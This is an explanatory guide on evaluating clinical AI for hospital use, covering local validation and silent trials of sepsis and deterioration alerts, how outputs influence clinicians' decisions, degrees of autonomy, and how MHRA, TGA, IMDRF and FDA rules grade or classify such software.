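Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It outperformed the first version at every site, and its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of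 flagged patients had sepsis.

### What a local proposal adds

A manufacturer describes the context of use for every hospital that might buy the product, so an applicant proposing it to one health service needs to add that service's sites, the software version, the language, the connected systems and the excluded uses.

The sites matter because the same score can mean different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need one of 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients. Performance also varies by department. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments,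 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The statement should give the product's version number and alert threshold. In August 2025, 95 US healthcare organisations were using the second version of the Epic sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the first, so a sponsor who cited only "the Epic sepsis model" could be relying on evidence for a version the hospital did not have.

Language matters if the system processes notes or speech. An AI scribe that works well in English may fail when a doctor and patient switch to Mandarin halfway through a consultation.

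The model gets its inputs from connected systems, so delays in those systems also delay its scores. Epic advises against relying on the second model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. A panel should ask how soon laboratory results reach the software and what staff see when an input is missing.

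Excluded uses are broader than contraindications because they also include uses that might be safe but that nobody has evaluated. For instance, once deterioration scores are in the record, managers may want to use them to allocate beds.

### A vague statement made precise

A sponsor of version A might first write, "The AI alert will help clinical staff to identify deteriorating patients earlier across the hospital." The sponsor of version B could use the same sentence. A better version, again constructed, would be:

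> Version 3.2 of the alert estimates the risk that an adult on a medical or surgical ward at the main site will die unexpectedly or become ill enough to need intensive care within 24 hours, whether or not an intensive care bed is free. It uses age, observations and blood results already in the hospital's record system. When the score is above the threshold of 40, it pages the patient's registered nurse, who reviews the patient in person. Routine observations continue unchanged. The hospital will not use the alert for patients receiving end-of-life care, or use its scores to allocate beds or assess staff.

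| Phrase | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Version 3.2, with a threshold of 40 | Updates or new thresholds that the panel has not seen |
| An adult on a medical or surgical ward at the main site | Children, maternity, the emergency department, intensive care and other sites |
| Within 24 hours | Counting an alert on Monday as correct because the patient collapsed on Friday |
| Whether or not a bed is free | Using transfers to intensive care as a substitute for deterioration |
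| Already in the hospital's record system | Test results that depend on information staff entered later |
| Registered nurse, who reviews the patient in person | Sending alerts to other staff, or dismissing them from a desk |
| Routine observations continue unchanged | Version B |
| Not for end-of-life care, beds or assessing staff | Gradual spread to patients and purposes that nobody has tested |

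The precise statement also gives the hospital something to test. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 30,000 admissions in the constructed case fall within the stated context of use.

### Local validation and the silent trial

Local validation means testing the system on the health service's own patients and data before relying on it. The hospital first specifies the software version, the threshold, the definition of the outcome and the result it would accept. It also has to choose whether to count scores or patients, and over what period. The second Epic model rescores patients every 15 minutes, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis, although up to 26% of flagged patients developed it at some point in their stay. The lower figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer every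 alert.

The definition of the outcome can also change the result. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

The team then runs the model on past admissions, which is quick and may be enough to reject a poor product. The analysts have to reconstruct what the record contained at each moment, because the model will look too good if they give it a blood result that the laboratory had not yet reported. If the hospital wants the model to warn staff before they notice a problem, Yang and colleagues recommend separately analysing the predictions made before staff showed signs of suspicion, such as a note or a test order.

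If the results are good enough, a silent trial follows. *STEP* (2026) describes software for running such trials in digital pathology. It defines a silent trial as a prospective test of a frozen system on live clinical data, in the setting where staff would use it, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. On the constructed hospital's wards, the alert would score patients around the clock and store the results while nurses worked as usual. The team would learn how often inputs were missing, how many alerts each ward would have received on a night shift, and how early those alerts would have come.

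Hiding the output also keeps it from affecting the outcome used to evaluate the model. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the alerts were live and may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where the model's scores went into the record for more than five months without clinicians seeing them.

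Next, someone has to determine what happened to the patients. For the constructed alert, clinicians who cannot see the scores should review the records of patients who may have deteriorated, plus a random sample of the rest. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. There were no formal guidelines for these trials. An international project called CANAIRI is developing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

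A failed silent trial can still be useful. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets. The new datasets were essential because a model adjusted to fit one group of patients will do well on that group.

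A silent trial cannot establish whether nurses will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. If the people running the trial look at live scores, they may see a very high one for a patient whom the ward believes to be well, so the hospital should decide beforehand whether they must call the ward. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a team in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) that tested AI on chest X-rays and reviewed the AI's outputs only afterwards. The team then used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

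### The constructed alert after a silent trial

Suppose the hospital in our example runs a silent trial for three months. About 300 patients deteriorate and the alert flags 180 of them, so its local sensitivity is 60%. Chance could plausibly shift this estimate by five or six percentage points in either direction, far too little to reach the developer's claimed 80%. For a group that makes up a tenth of these patients, the margin would be about 18 points, so the hospital would need a longer trial to learn whether the alert works equally well for everyone.

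Specificity is still 90%. Over a full year, the figures would change as follows.

| Constructed case, per year | Developer's claim | Local result |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 960 | 720 |
| Total alerts | 3,840 | 3,600 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Flagged patients whom the existing score also finds | 650 | 560 |
| Additional patients found | 310 | 160 |
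| Alerts per additional patient | About 12 | About 23 |

The nurses' workload hardly changes, but the gain falls by almost half. Using the existing score and the alert together, the hospital would now find at most 860 of the 1,200 deteriorating patients, or 72%. The sponsor of version A had promised timely reviews for 75% of them. The hospital would miss this target even if nurses answered every alert at once, so the sponsor would have to lower the promise, improve the alert or withdraw the proposal.

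The result is worse for version B, where the number of patients who deteriorate after the model scores them as low risk would double, from 240 to 480.

### When local use goes beyond the intended purpose

The simplest way to compare local use with the manufacturer's intended purpose is to copy the manufacturer's statement from the instructions for use and set the local statement beside it, element by element. A narrower local use is rarely a problem. If the local use is broader in any element, the applicant can drop the extra use, ask the manufacturer to extend the intended purpose, or find out what the law requires of a hospital that goes ahead anyway. The manufacturer cannot extend the purpose just by rewording its statement. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains that a product with a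 broader purpose must meet the essential requirements in those broader circumstances.

In Great Britain, using a device in a way that its instructions do not describe is "off-label" use. Under the MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device*, a hospital that does this without the manufacturer's approval acts at its own risk and may be liable if a patient is injured. If no suitable device exists, staff should document a risk assessment, take precautions, tell the patient about the off-label use during the consent procedure and note it in the patient's record. A surgeon with one unusual case can follow these steps, but they would be very hard to follow for an alert that runs in the background of 30,000 admissions.

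A hospital can also become a manufacturer. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated in January 2026, says this may happen when a health institution develops device software, uses a device for a purpose other than the manufacturer's, or assigns a medical purpose to a product that is not an approved medical device. Version B could therefore make a British hospital the manufacturer of the alert.

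The health institution exemption spares hospitals that make a device from some of a manufacturer's duties if they use it only on or near their own premises and do not transfer it to another legal entity. Giving a copy to a neighbouring NHS trust, even for free, would count as placing the device on the market. The exemption has a weak legal basis for software because the regulations exempt only devices for testing samples such as blood. MHRA extends it to other devices as a long-standing practice, which it intends to put into law. In December 2025, MHRA set out what it expects of hospitals that use the exemption, including quality management, technical documentation and continued monitoring. It also encouraged them to look for an existing product first and to tell patients when a device was made under the exemption.

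Northern Ireland follows separate guidance in line with EU rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Hospitals may make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but they must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. The EU has been revising its laws on devices and AI, so a hospital there should check the current text before relying on either rule.

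In Australia, the TGA defines off-label use by the purpose in a product's entry on the national register. Its February 2026 guidance covers cloud-based software that predicts patient outcomes, according to Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026), so the constructed alert would probably need regulatory approval. Australia exempts some software that only supports a health professional's decisions. LegalVision's list of conditions includes that the software must not process medical images or signals from another device and must not replace clinical judgement. An opinion article, The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, reports that the TGA does not allow AI-based devices to use this exemption and restated its position in January 2026, so Version A may not qualify even if it appears to meet the conditions. Williams,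 Teague and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthcare software* that the TGA has also made medical software an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027. An Australian hospital that plans to build its own tool should ask the TGA how the rules apply before starting a trial.

### General-purpose language models

Stating the context of use assumes that the system's purpose is known in advance. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter, translate a leaflet or suggest a diagnosis, and the user chooses the purpose with each request. Suppose the hospital in the constructed example gives all its staff a chat assistant for office work. A nurse who pastes in a patient's observations and asks whether the patient is deteriorating is using it for the same purpose as the deterioration alert. Unlike the alert, the assistant has no set threshold and has not been validated or approved for that use.

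This can also have legal consequences. A hospital that told British nurses to use the assistant this way could be assigning a medical purpose to an unapproved product, which the MHRA lists as manufacturing. The TGA's guidance covers chatbots that use language models to apply clinical triage protocols.

A panel can approve a language model for specific tasks, such as drafting discharge letters in English from the records of adult inpatients, for the discharging doctor to edit. The applicant would write a separate statement for each task, and the hospital could test the model on each one. Approval for "the use of a language model" would be too broad to be useful, however capable the model is, because nobody could test a context of use that includes everything.

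The way staff reach the model strongly affects how far its use can be limited. If a button in the record system sends a fixed set of documents with fixed instructions, the inputs and the type of output are known, and staff cannot easily use the model for anything else. An open chat window has no such limits. The hospital can forbid clinical questions and train its staff, but it will only know whether they comply if someone reviews a sample of what they type. A panel that approves an open chat window should assume that some staff will ask it about patients.

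The statement should also describe the version more fully, identifying the model, the prompts and the underlying documents, because a change to any of them can alter the output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new models, organisations change their prompts and the documents change over time. For high-risk uses, the paper recommends a silent trial, in which the model runs alongside existing work and its output is recorded but not acted on. The contract should require the supplier to keep the model version fixed during this trial. Where the output directly influences what users do, the paper suggests a limited rollout with stopping criteria agreed in advance.

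Applicants will often have to produce this local evidence themselves. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, which covers systems that can carry out multi-step tasks, counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmark datasets, 38 that used simulations and only six that were pilot deployments in clinical work. A high benchmark score is a good reason to test a model on the hospital's own discharge letters, but the panel cannot tell from it how often those letters will leave out a change of medication.

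## Describing how the output affects a decision

Sponsors often call their products "decision support", which implies that a person still makes the decision. They could use the phrase for both versions of the constructed alert, but it would be accurate only for version A, because in version B no nurse makes the decision to reduce a patient's observations.

The word "aid" is no more informative. In N81, IMDRF describes a hypothetical product that searches health records to aid the diagnosis of prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes. Clinicians review everyone who scores above a threshold but aren't told about anyone below it. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would be much more dangerous if it were used to detect patients who could collapse within a day.

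### Seven questions to answer instead

A panel can learn more from the answers to seven plain questions. If a system affects more than one decision, the applicant should answer the questions separately for each decision.

| Question | Version A (constructed) | What version B adds (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does the output affect? | Whether a nurse reviews the patient now | How often nurses check the patient |
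| What form does it take? | A page to the nurse | A new observation schedule |
| When does it arrive? | Up to 24 hours before the patient deteriorates | Before the next routine check |
| Who sees it? | The patient's registered nurse | Nobody, unless a nurse notices the new schedule |
| What other evidence does that person have? | The patient, the record and the usual observations | Fewer recent observations |
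| What happens if nobody acts? | Usual care continues | The patient gets fewer observations |
| Can staff reverse the effect? | Yes, an unnecessary review costs only time | They can restore the schedule, but not recover the missed readings |

The question about inaction shows the difference between the two versions most clearly. If every nurse ignored the system, patients would receive the same care as now under version A, but under version B the hospital would still reduce observations in about 26,000 admissions a year.

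A proposal can easily overstate how much other evidence users have when they check the output. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is confused or struggling to breathe, whatever the score. A doctor checking the score from another building may have only the record that supplied the model's inputs. If a blood pressure reading in that record is wrong, it will distort both the score and the doctor's check.

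### Timing, role and type of output

N81 has more formal terms for the same description. An output can come early, midway or late in a care task. Sorting patients by urgency is early, outlining an organ on a scan for treatment planning is midway, and recommending a dose is late. IMDRF treats these phases as reference points and gives more weight to where the output falls in relation to the final decision. A late output leaves less time to correct it, but an early one can determine whether the later steps happen. IMDRF also suggests asking whether users have enough time to review the basis for the output.

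The software's role is how it relates to current practice and to the other steps in the task. It may add to what staff already do or replace part of it. Two of IMDRF's questions are especially useful here: whether the software creates a single point of failure, and whether its output is the only information driving the next action. For Version A, the answer to both is no, because the existing warning score and routine observations continue. Version B comes close to creating a single point of failure because the software cuts the observations nurses use to calculate the existing score.

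N81 also distinguishes three types of output: clinical interpretations or interventions, such as a diagnosis, a probability of disease or a recommended dose; workflow recommendations, which concern an intermediate step, such as which extra test to order; and data for a medical purpose, such as the measured volume of an organ. Version A produces a clinical interpretation. Version B's new schedules would count as workflow recommendations only if staff could decline them before they took effect.

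The way a system presents its output can also affect decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, showed 228 US critical care physicians advice from one sepsis model in one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. With a single recommendation, physicians chose a treatment that experts had rated as optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without AI.

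Only the difference between showing a single recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically significant, so the study did not establish that any form was better than no AI. The less prescriptive forms did not lead to better decisions, although they sound safer and earlier research had suggested they would protect physicians' own reasoning. The study still gives a panel good reason to ask for a picture of the screen staff will see.

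### Four degrees of autonomy

The degree of autonomy is how far the output takes effect without a person approving it. N81 has four.

| Degree | What happens to the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A person considers it when making the decision | A nurse decides how to respond to an alert |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a person is watching and can intervene | A pump adjusts a patient's insulin while a nurse watches and can stop it |
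| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a person for some results only | Software files normal X-rays and sends abnormal ones to a radiologist |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without a person | A pump adjusts a patient's insulin with nobody watching |

Version A is non-autonomous. Version B is conditionally autonomous, because high scores go to a nurse but low scores change the patient's care directly. Sending a senior nurse a weekly list of reductions would not make version B supervised, because the nurse would see most of them too late to intervene. It could fairly be called supervised if the senior nurse saw every reduction as it happened and had time to cancel it. If a nurse had to approve each reduction first, this part of version B would also be non-autonomous.

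A non-autonomous system can still have a strong influence. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors diagnosed 100 ear images without AI and again, three months later, with an AI system's suggestions. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings, and in 79.2% of those, their second diagnosis matched the AI's. Conversely, software that automatically turns a scan the right way up is autonomous but has almost no influence on the diagnosis. The proposal should therefore describe influence and autonomy separately. IMDRF intends such descriptions to inform the scales that regulators use to grade risk.

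### Influence that a proposal can miss

Some software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, which makes other patients wait longer. A sponsor may overlook this effect because the radiologist still interprets every scan. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled these waits in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In their brain imaging examples, the software shortened waits for the conditions it was designed to detect but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent conditions. They assumed that a single radiologist read all the scans, which gives the largest possible reductions and increases in waiting time. A panel should ask which urgent conditions the software is not designed to detect, and how much longer patients with those conditions will wait.

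Sorting can also speed up reports without clearly speeding up diagnosis, so a sponsor who measures only reporting time may overstate the benefit to patients. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five NHS trusts that switched AI sorting on or off at random each day. Sorting cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that reports did not arrive early enough to affect the later steps, perhaps because the trusts had little spare capacity for immediate reporting and follow-up tests.

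**Filtering out normal results.** *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not currently allow. The paper cites studies in which such software had a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. There is no agreed definition of "normal", and the right response to a normal X-ray depends on the patient. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

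Filtering also removes the usual way of finding errors, because the X-rays filed as normal have no radiologist's report to audit. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software calls normal. The selection would have to be large. If 3,000 of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays are abnormal and the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, it would file 3,530 X-rays as normal, including 30 abnormal ones. Radiologists who re-read 5% of these, or about 177, would expect to see only one or two of the 30.

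If an order form opens with one drug already ticked, a doctor who signs it unchanged has ordered that drug. Designers can also make it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated diagnostic system for psychologists, the user can accept the AI's recommendation with one click but has to complete an extra confirmation step to override it. The extra step is meant to discourage impulsive changes. It may be sensible if the AI is usually right, but it still influences the decision. An applicant can describe this influence by counting the steps needed to accept the output and to reject it.

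**Summarising a record.** A doctor can question a wrong statement in an AI summary but is unlikely to notice a missing fact. If the summary leaves out a previous reaction to a drug, the doctor may prescribe that drug again. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study of a related task, drafting X-ray reports. Reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports.

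Those rates are almost the same, but a radiologist who checks an AI draft can also look at the X-ray. A doctor who reads a summary to save time may never open the full record, so the same omission rate could do more harm. The proposal should specify whether users will also read the original documents, and the hospital should test for omissions by comparing summaries with complete records.

**Scheduling and bed allocation.** Suppose a clinic's software double-books appointment slots for patients it predicts will not come. When the prediction is wrong, two patients arrive and one has to wait. If people with insecure jobs or poor transport miss more appointments, the software will double-book them more often, so they will also wait more often when they do come. A tool that ranks patients for beds similarly affects who stays longer in the emergency department. Sponsors tend to describe these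 tools as operational, but the panel should still ask who will wait longer because of the output.

### Measuring influence in a pilot

The sponsor's description of how the output influences decisions is a prediction until the hospital tests it. In the most direct test, clinicians record a decision, see the output, and then record their decision again. The hospital then reports how often decisions changed and in which direction.

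Suppose the constructed hospital does this for version A with 200 patients. A nurse examines each patient and records whether to call a doctor, then sees the alert's result and decides again. Later, senior clinicians who cannot see the alert's results judge which patients needed a doctor. The alert disagrees with the nurse's first decision in 50 cases, and the nurse changes the decision in 30 of those.

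| Change after seeing the alert (constructed) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From not calling a doctor to calling one | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| From calling a doctor to not calling one | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All changes | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The alert changed 15% of all decisions and 60% of the decisions it conflicted with. The hospital should report both figures, because staff may follow a tool whenever it conflicts with their decision, even if it rarely does. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI for the specialist meetings that plan cancer treatment, recommends reporting how often the AI's recommendation differs from the meeting's first decision and how often the specialists then adopt it. In the only study it found with both figures, the AI's recommendation differed from the meeting's in about 30% of cases, and the specialists changed theirs in about half of those,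 or 15% of all cases.

In the constructed pilot, the number of correct decisions rises by six, or three percentage points. A sponsor who reported only that gain would leave out most of the alert's influence. The worst result is in the middle row, where nurses had correctly decided to call a doctor for six patients but then did not call.

With 200 cases, the hospital can estimate fairly well how often the output changes a decision, at roughly 10% to 20% of cases, but it cannot tell whether the changes helped. If good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. A random sample of 200 admissions would include only about eight patients who deteriorate, so the hospital would probably add difficult cases. The 15% rate would then describe that mixture, and the rate on an ordinary ward might be much lower.

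### Results and limits of before-and-after studies

The largest recent example from routine care is Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. At two NHS hospitals, pathologists completed and locked their reports on 386 patients' biopsies before seeing the AI's results. They later changed the diagnosis or cancer grade in 21 cases (5.4%), and five of those changes could have affected the patient's treatment or monitoring. Two changes were to the diagnosis and 19 were to the grade, which rose in 12 cases and fell in seven.

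In ten of the 19 grade changes, the final grade differed from the AI's, so pathologists were not simply accepting its answer. In two of those ten, the AI had suggested a higher grade than the original, but the final grade was lower. Under the study's rules, many disagreements went to another pathologist. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI and the extra opinion. To separate the two, a hospital could send some cases for another opinion without showing anyone the AI's result.

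The first decision may not be a true baseline either. One pathologist saw a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering another test, but reported the biopsy as benign, expecting the AI to flag the area if the test was necessary. The AI flagged it, and the final diagnosis was cancer. In the records, this looks like a cancer that the pathologist missed and the AI found, but the pathologist had relied on the AI before seeing its result. The method was also slow, and a third hospital managed only 11 cases this way because of the extra data entry and mandatory reviews.

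Written cases are a relatively quick way to test how an AI recommendation affects decisions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, then revised them after seeing an AI recommendation. They changed 84% of their plans in some way. Agreement with clinical guidance, scored on a four-level scale, rose for 25.5% of plans and fell for 3.0%. The physicians left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% in specialist cases, where they had less experience. The test was done on paper with one physician per scenario, and another AI model scored the plans, so the results give little indication of how often a busy doctor would change a real plan.

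In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated unit changed a dose in 105 of 228 decisions (46%) after seeing an AI suggestion. The rate of change seems to depend heavily on the task, so a sponsor cannot take it from a study of a different task. Changes can also be for better or worse. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports 91 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong when doctors used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer.

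The decisions with and without AI should be made close together in time. Yi and colleagues found that doctors corrected 384 errors in the session with AI and made 46 new ones. But in 33 of those 46, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the AI's suggestion could not have persuaded them to change it. The sessions were three months apart, so some changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

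Participants also have to follow the procedure. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, six participants did not follow the study's instructions, all of them in the group that was supposed to form an opinion before consulting the AI. Software that hides the output until the clinician has saved a decision would help prevent this.

For doses and treatment plans, the hospital should also record what changed and by how much, because counting whether clinicians followed the advice is not enough. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians often responded to a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but adjusting the drugs that raise blood pressure. A simple count would record this as rejecting the advice, although the AI may well have influenced the choice.

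If staff have no time to record a first decision, or the output arrives before they have seen the patient, the hospital can compare days with and without the system. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department that switched its AI on and off on alternating days. Doctors had to revise the diagnosis the next day in 5.7% of 262 examinations with AI and 8.6% of 405 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This method shows the overall effect on results, but not which decisions the AI changed.

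A hospital can use routine records to keep measuring the system's influence on decisions after the pilot. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan clinics that gives a red warning when it detects a serious problem. The researchers tracked how many visits started with a red warning and how many still had one at the end. Over time, clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool warned them. A hospital that counted only the decisions staff changed after a warning would leave out the mistakes they had learned to avoid.

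None of these studies fully covers version B, because in that version no nurse makes a decision after the software scores a patient as low risk. During a silent trial, the hospital can still record how often nurses would choose to observe each patient and compare this with the software's schedule. If the software scheduled fewer observations than the nurse would for 50 of 200 patients, version B would change the care of all 50.

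## Grading the degree of influence

A review panel cannot examine every proposal as closely as one for software that flags patients at risk of dying, so it needs a way to decide which proposals deserve the most scrutiny. Five published schemes grade software by its influence on decisions, or by something similar. Authorities in Singapore and Victoria wrote two of them for health services. Device and drug regulators wrote the other three for different purposes, so a panel that borrows their categories can easily misread them.

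The hypothetical hospital has four proposals to grade: versions A and B of the alert, an ambient scribe whose drafts doctors check and sign, and a scheduling tool that double-books clinic slots without anyone's approval.

### The device regulators' matrix

The oldest of the five is a matrix in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually called N12. It covers software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. The manufacturer grades the product by how significant its information is to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

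IMDRF defines three levels of significance. Software *informs* clinical management if it provides information, such as a list of treatment options, that will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It *drives* clinical management if the information guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting risk, helping with a diagnosis or detecting early signs of disease. It *treats or diagnoses* if staff will use the information to take an immediate or near-term action, or if the software delivers therapy through another device.

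A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy is still vital, for instance to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but the user normally has enough time to notice a wrong recommendation. In a non-serious condition, accuracy is important but not vital.

| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
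|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health and category I the lowest. A product that covers several conditions takes the highest category that applies. If lay people will use the software for a serious condition without specialist support, the manufacturer should treat the condition as critical. If a change to the software alters its stated purpose, the manufacturer needs to grade it again.

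IMDRF wanted a common vocabulary and said that the matrix was not a regulatory classification. It also recognised that safety depends on other factors, such as how heavily users rely on the output and whether they can spot an error. Most of these are missing from the matrix because they can't be determined from a manufacturer's statement of intended use. A hospital can find out about them, so its panel has less reason to omit them.

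Version A predicts deterioration and prompts a nurse's review, so it drives clinical management in a critical condition and falls into category III. Version B probably belongs there too, because its scores guide how often nurses check the patient. A panel could argue for category IV on the grounds that a low score works like a negative screening result that the hospital acts on at once. But the matrix doesn't account for the main difference between the versions, which is that nobody approves Version B's reduction in observations. IMDRF added degrees of autonomy in N81, which supplements the 2014 matrix.

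The scheduling tool is outside the scheme because IMDRF lists software for scheduling visits as an example of software that is not a medical device. A scribe that only drafts notes probably is too. If the scribe also suggested diagnoses, it would drive clinical management and could reach category III.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to determine which decision-support software is a medical device at all. US law excludes software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets them. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all four:

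1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

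The result is yes or no and doesn't grade the degree of influence, but two parts of the FDA's reasoning are still useful to a hospital.

The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that provides information and options, so a product that gives a specific output or directive fails it. In January 2026, the agency said it does not intend to enforce the rules for devices when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. According to the National Law Review, the FDA did not explain how it would judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one. A panel should not treat this exception as clearance, because the FDA may never have reviewed the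 product.

The FDA also considers how much time the user has to act. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the exception. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The agency reasons that someone facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software fails the fourth criterion. The agency also says that automation bias increases under time pressure.

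The FDA changed the wording of this part twice in a month. On 6 January it removed most of the language that automatically failed software for time-critical decisions on the third criterion. It left at least one such reference, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight, and a corrected version on 29 January deleted a leftover reference. The correction makes little practical difference, because these products still fail the fourth criterion and many examples in the corrected version cite both criteria. An applicant who quotes the guidance should give its exact date.

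Version A is very close to one of the FDA's examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings, detects signs of deterioration and alerts a health professional. The FDA counts this software as a device because repeated readings form a pattern, the output is specific and the decision is urgent. If the constructed hospital's nurses took readings too rarely to form a pattern, version A would still be a device on the other two grounds. Version B is also a device, and it is even further from meeting the fourth criterion because no professional receives a recommendation to review. Both versions are still classified the same way, because failing any one of the four criteria is enough to make a product a device.

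The status of scribes is less certain. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which does not have to meet the four criteria. The law firm considers it unclear how the agency views the full range of documentation tools. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA has also asked for comments on a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI, which could matter for scribes that do more than draft notes. The test is irrelevant to the scheduling tool because it makes no recommendations about diagnosis or treatment.

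### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has a more informative scheme, though it is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, then assesses the model's risk. If the risk is higher, the company needs stronger evidence that the model is credible.

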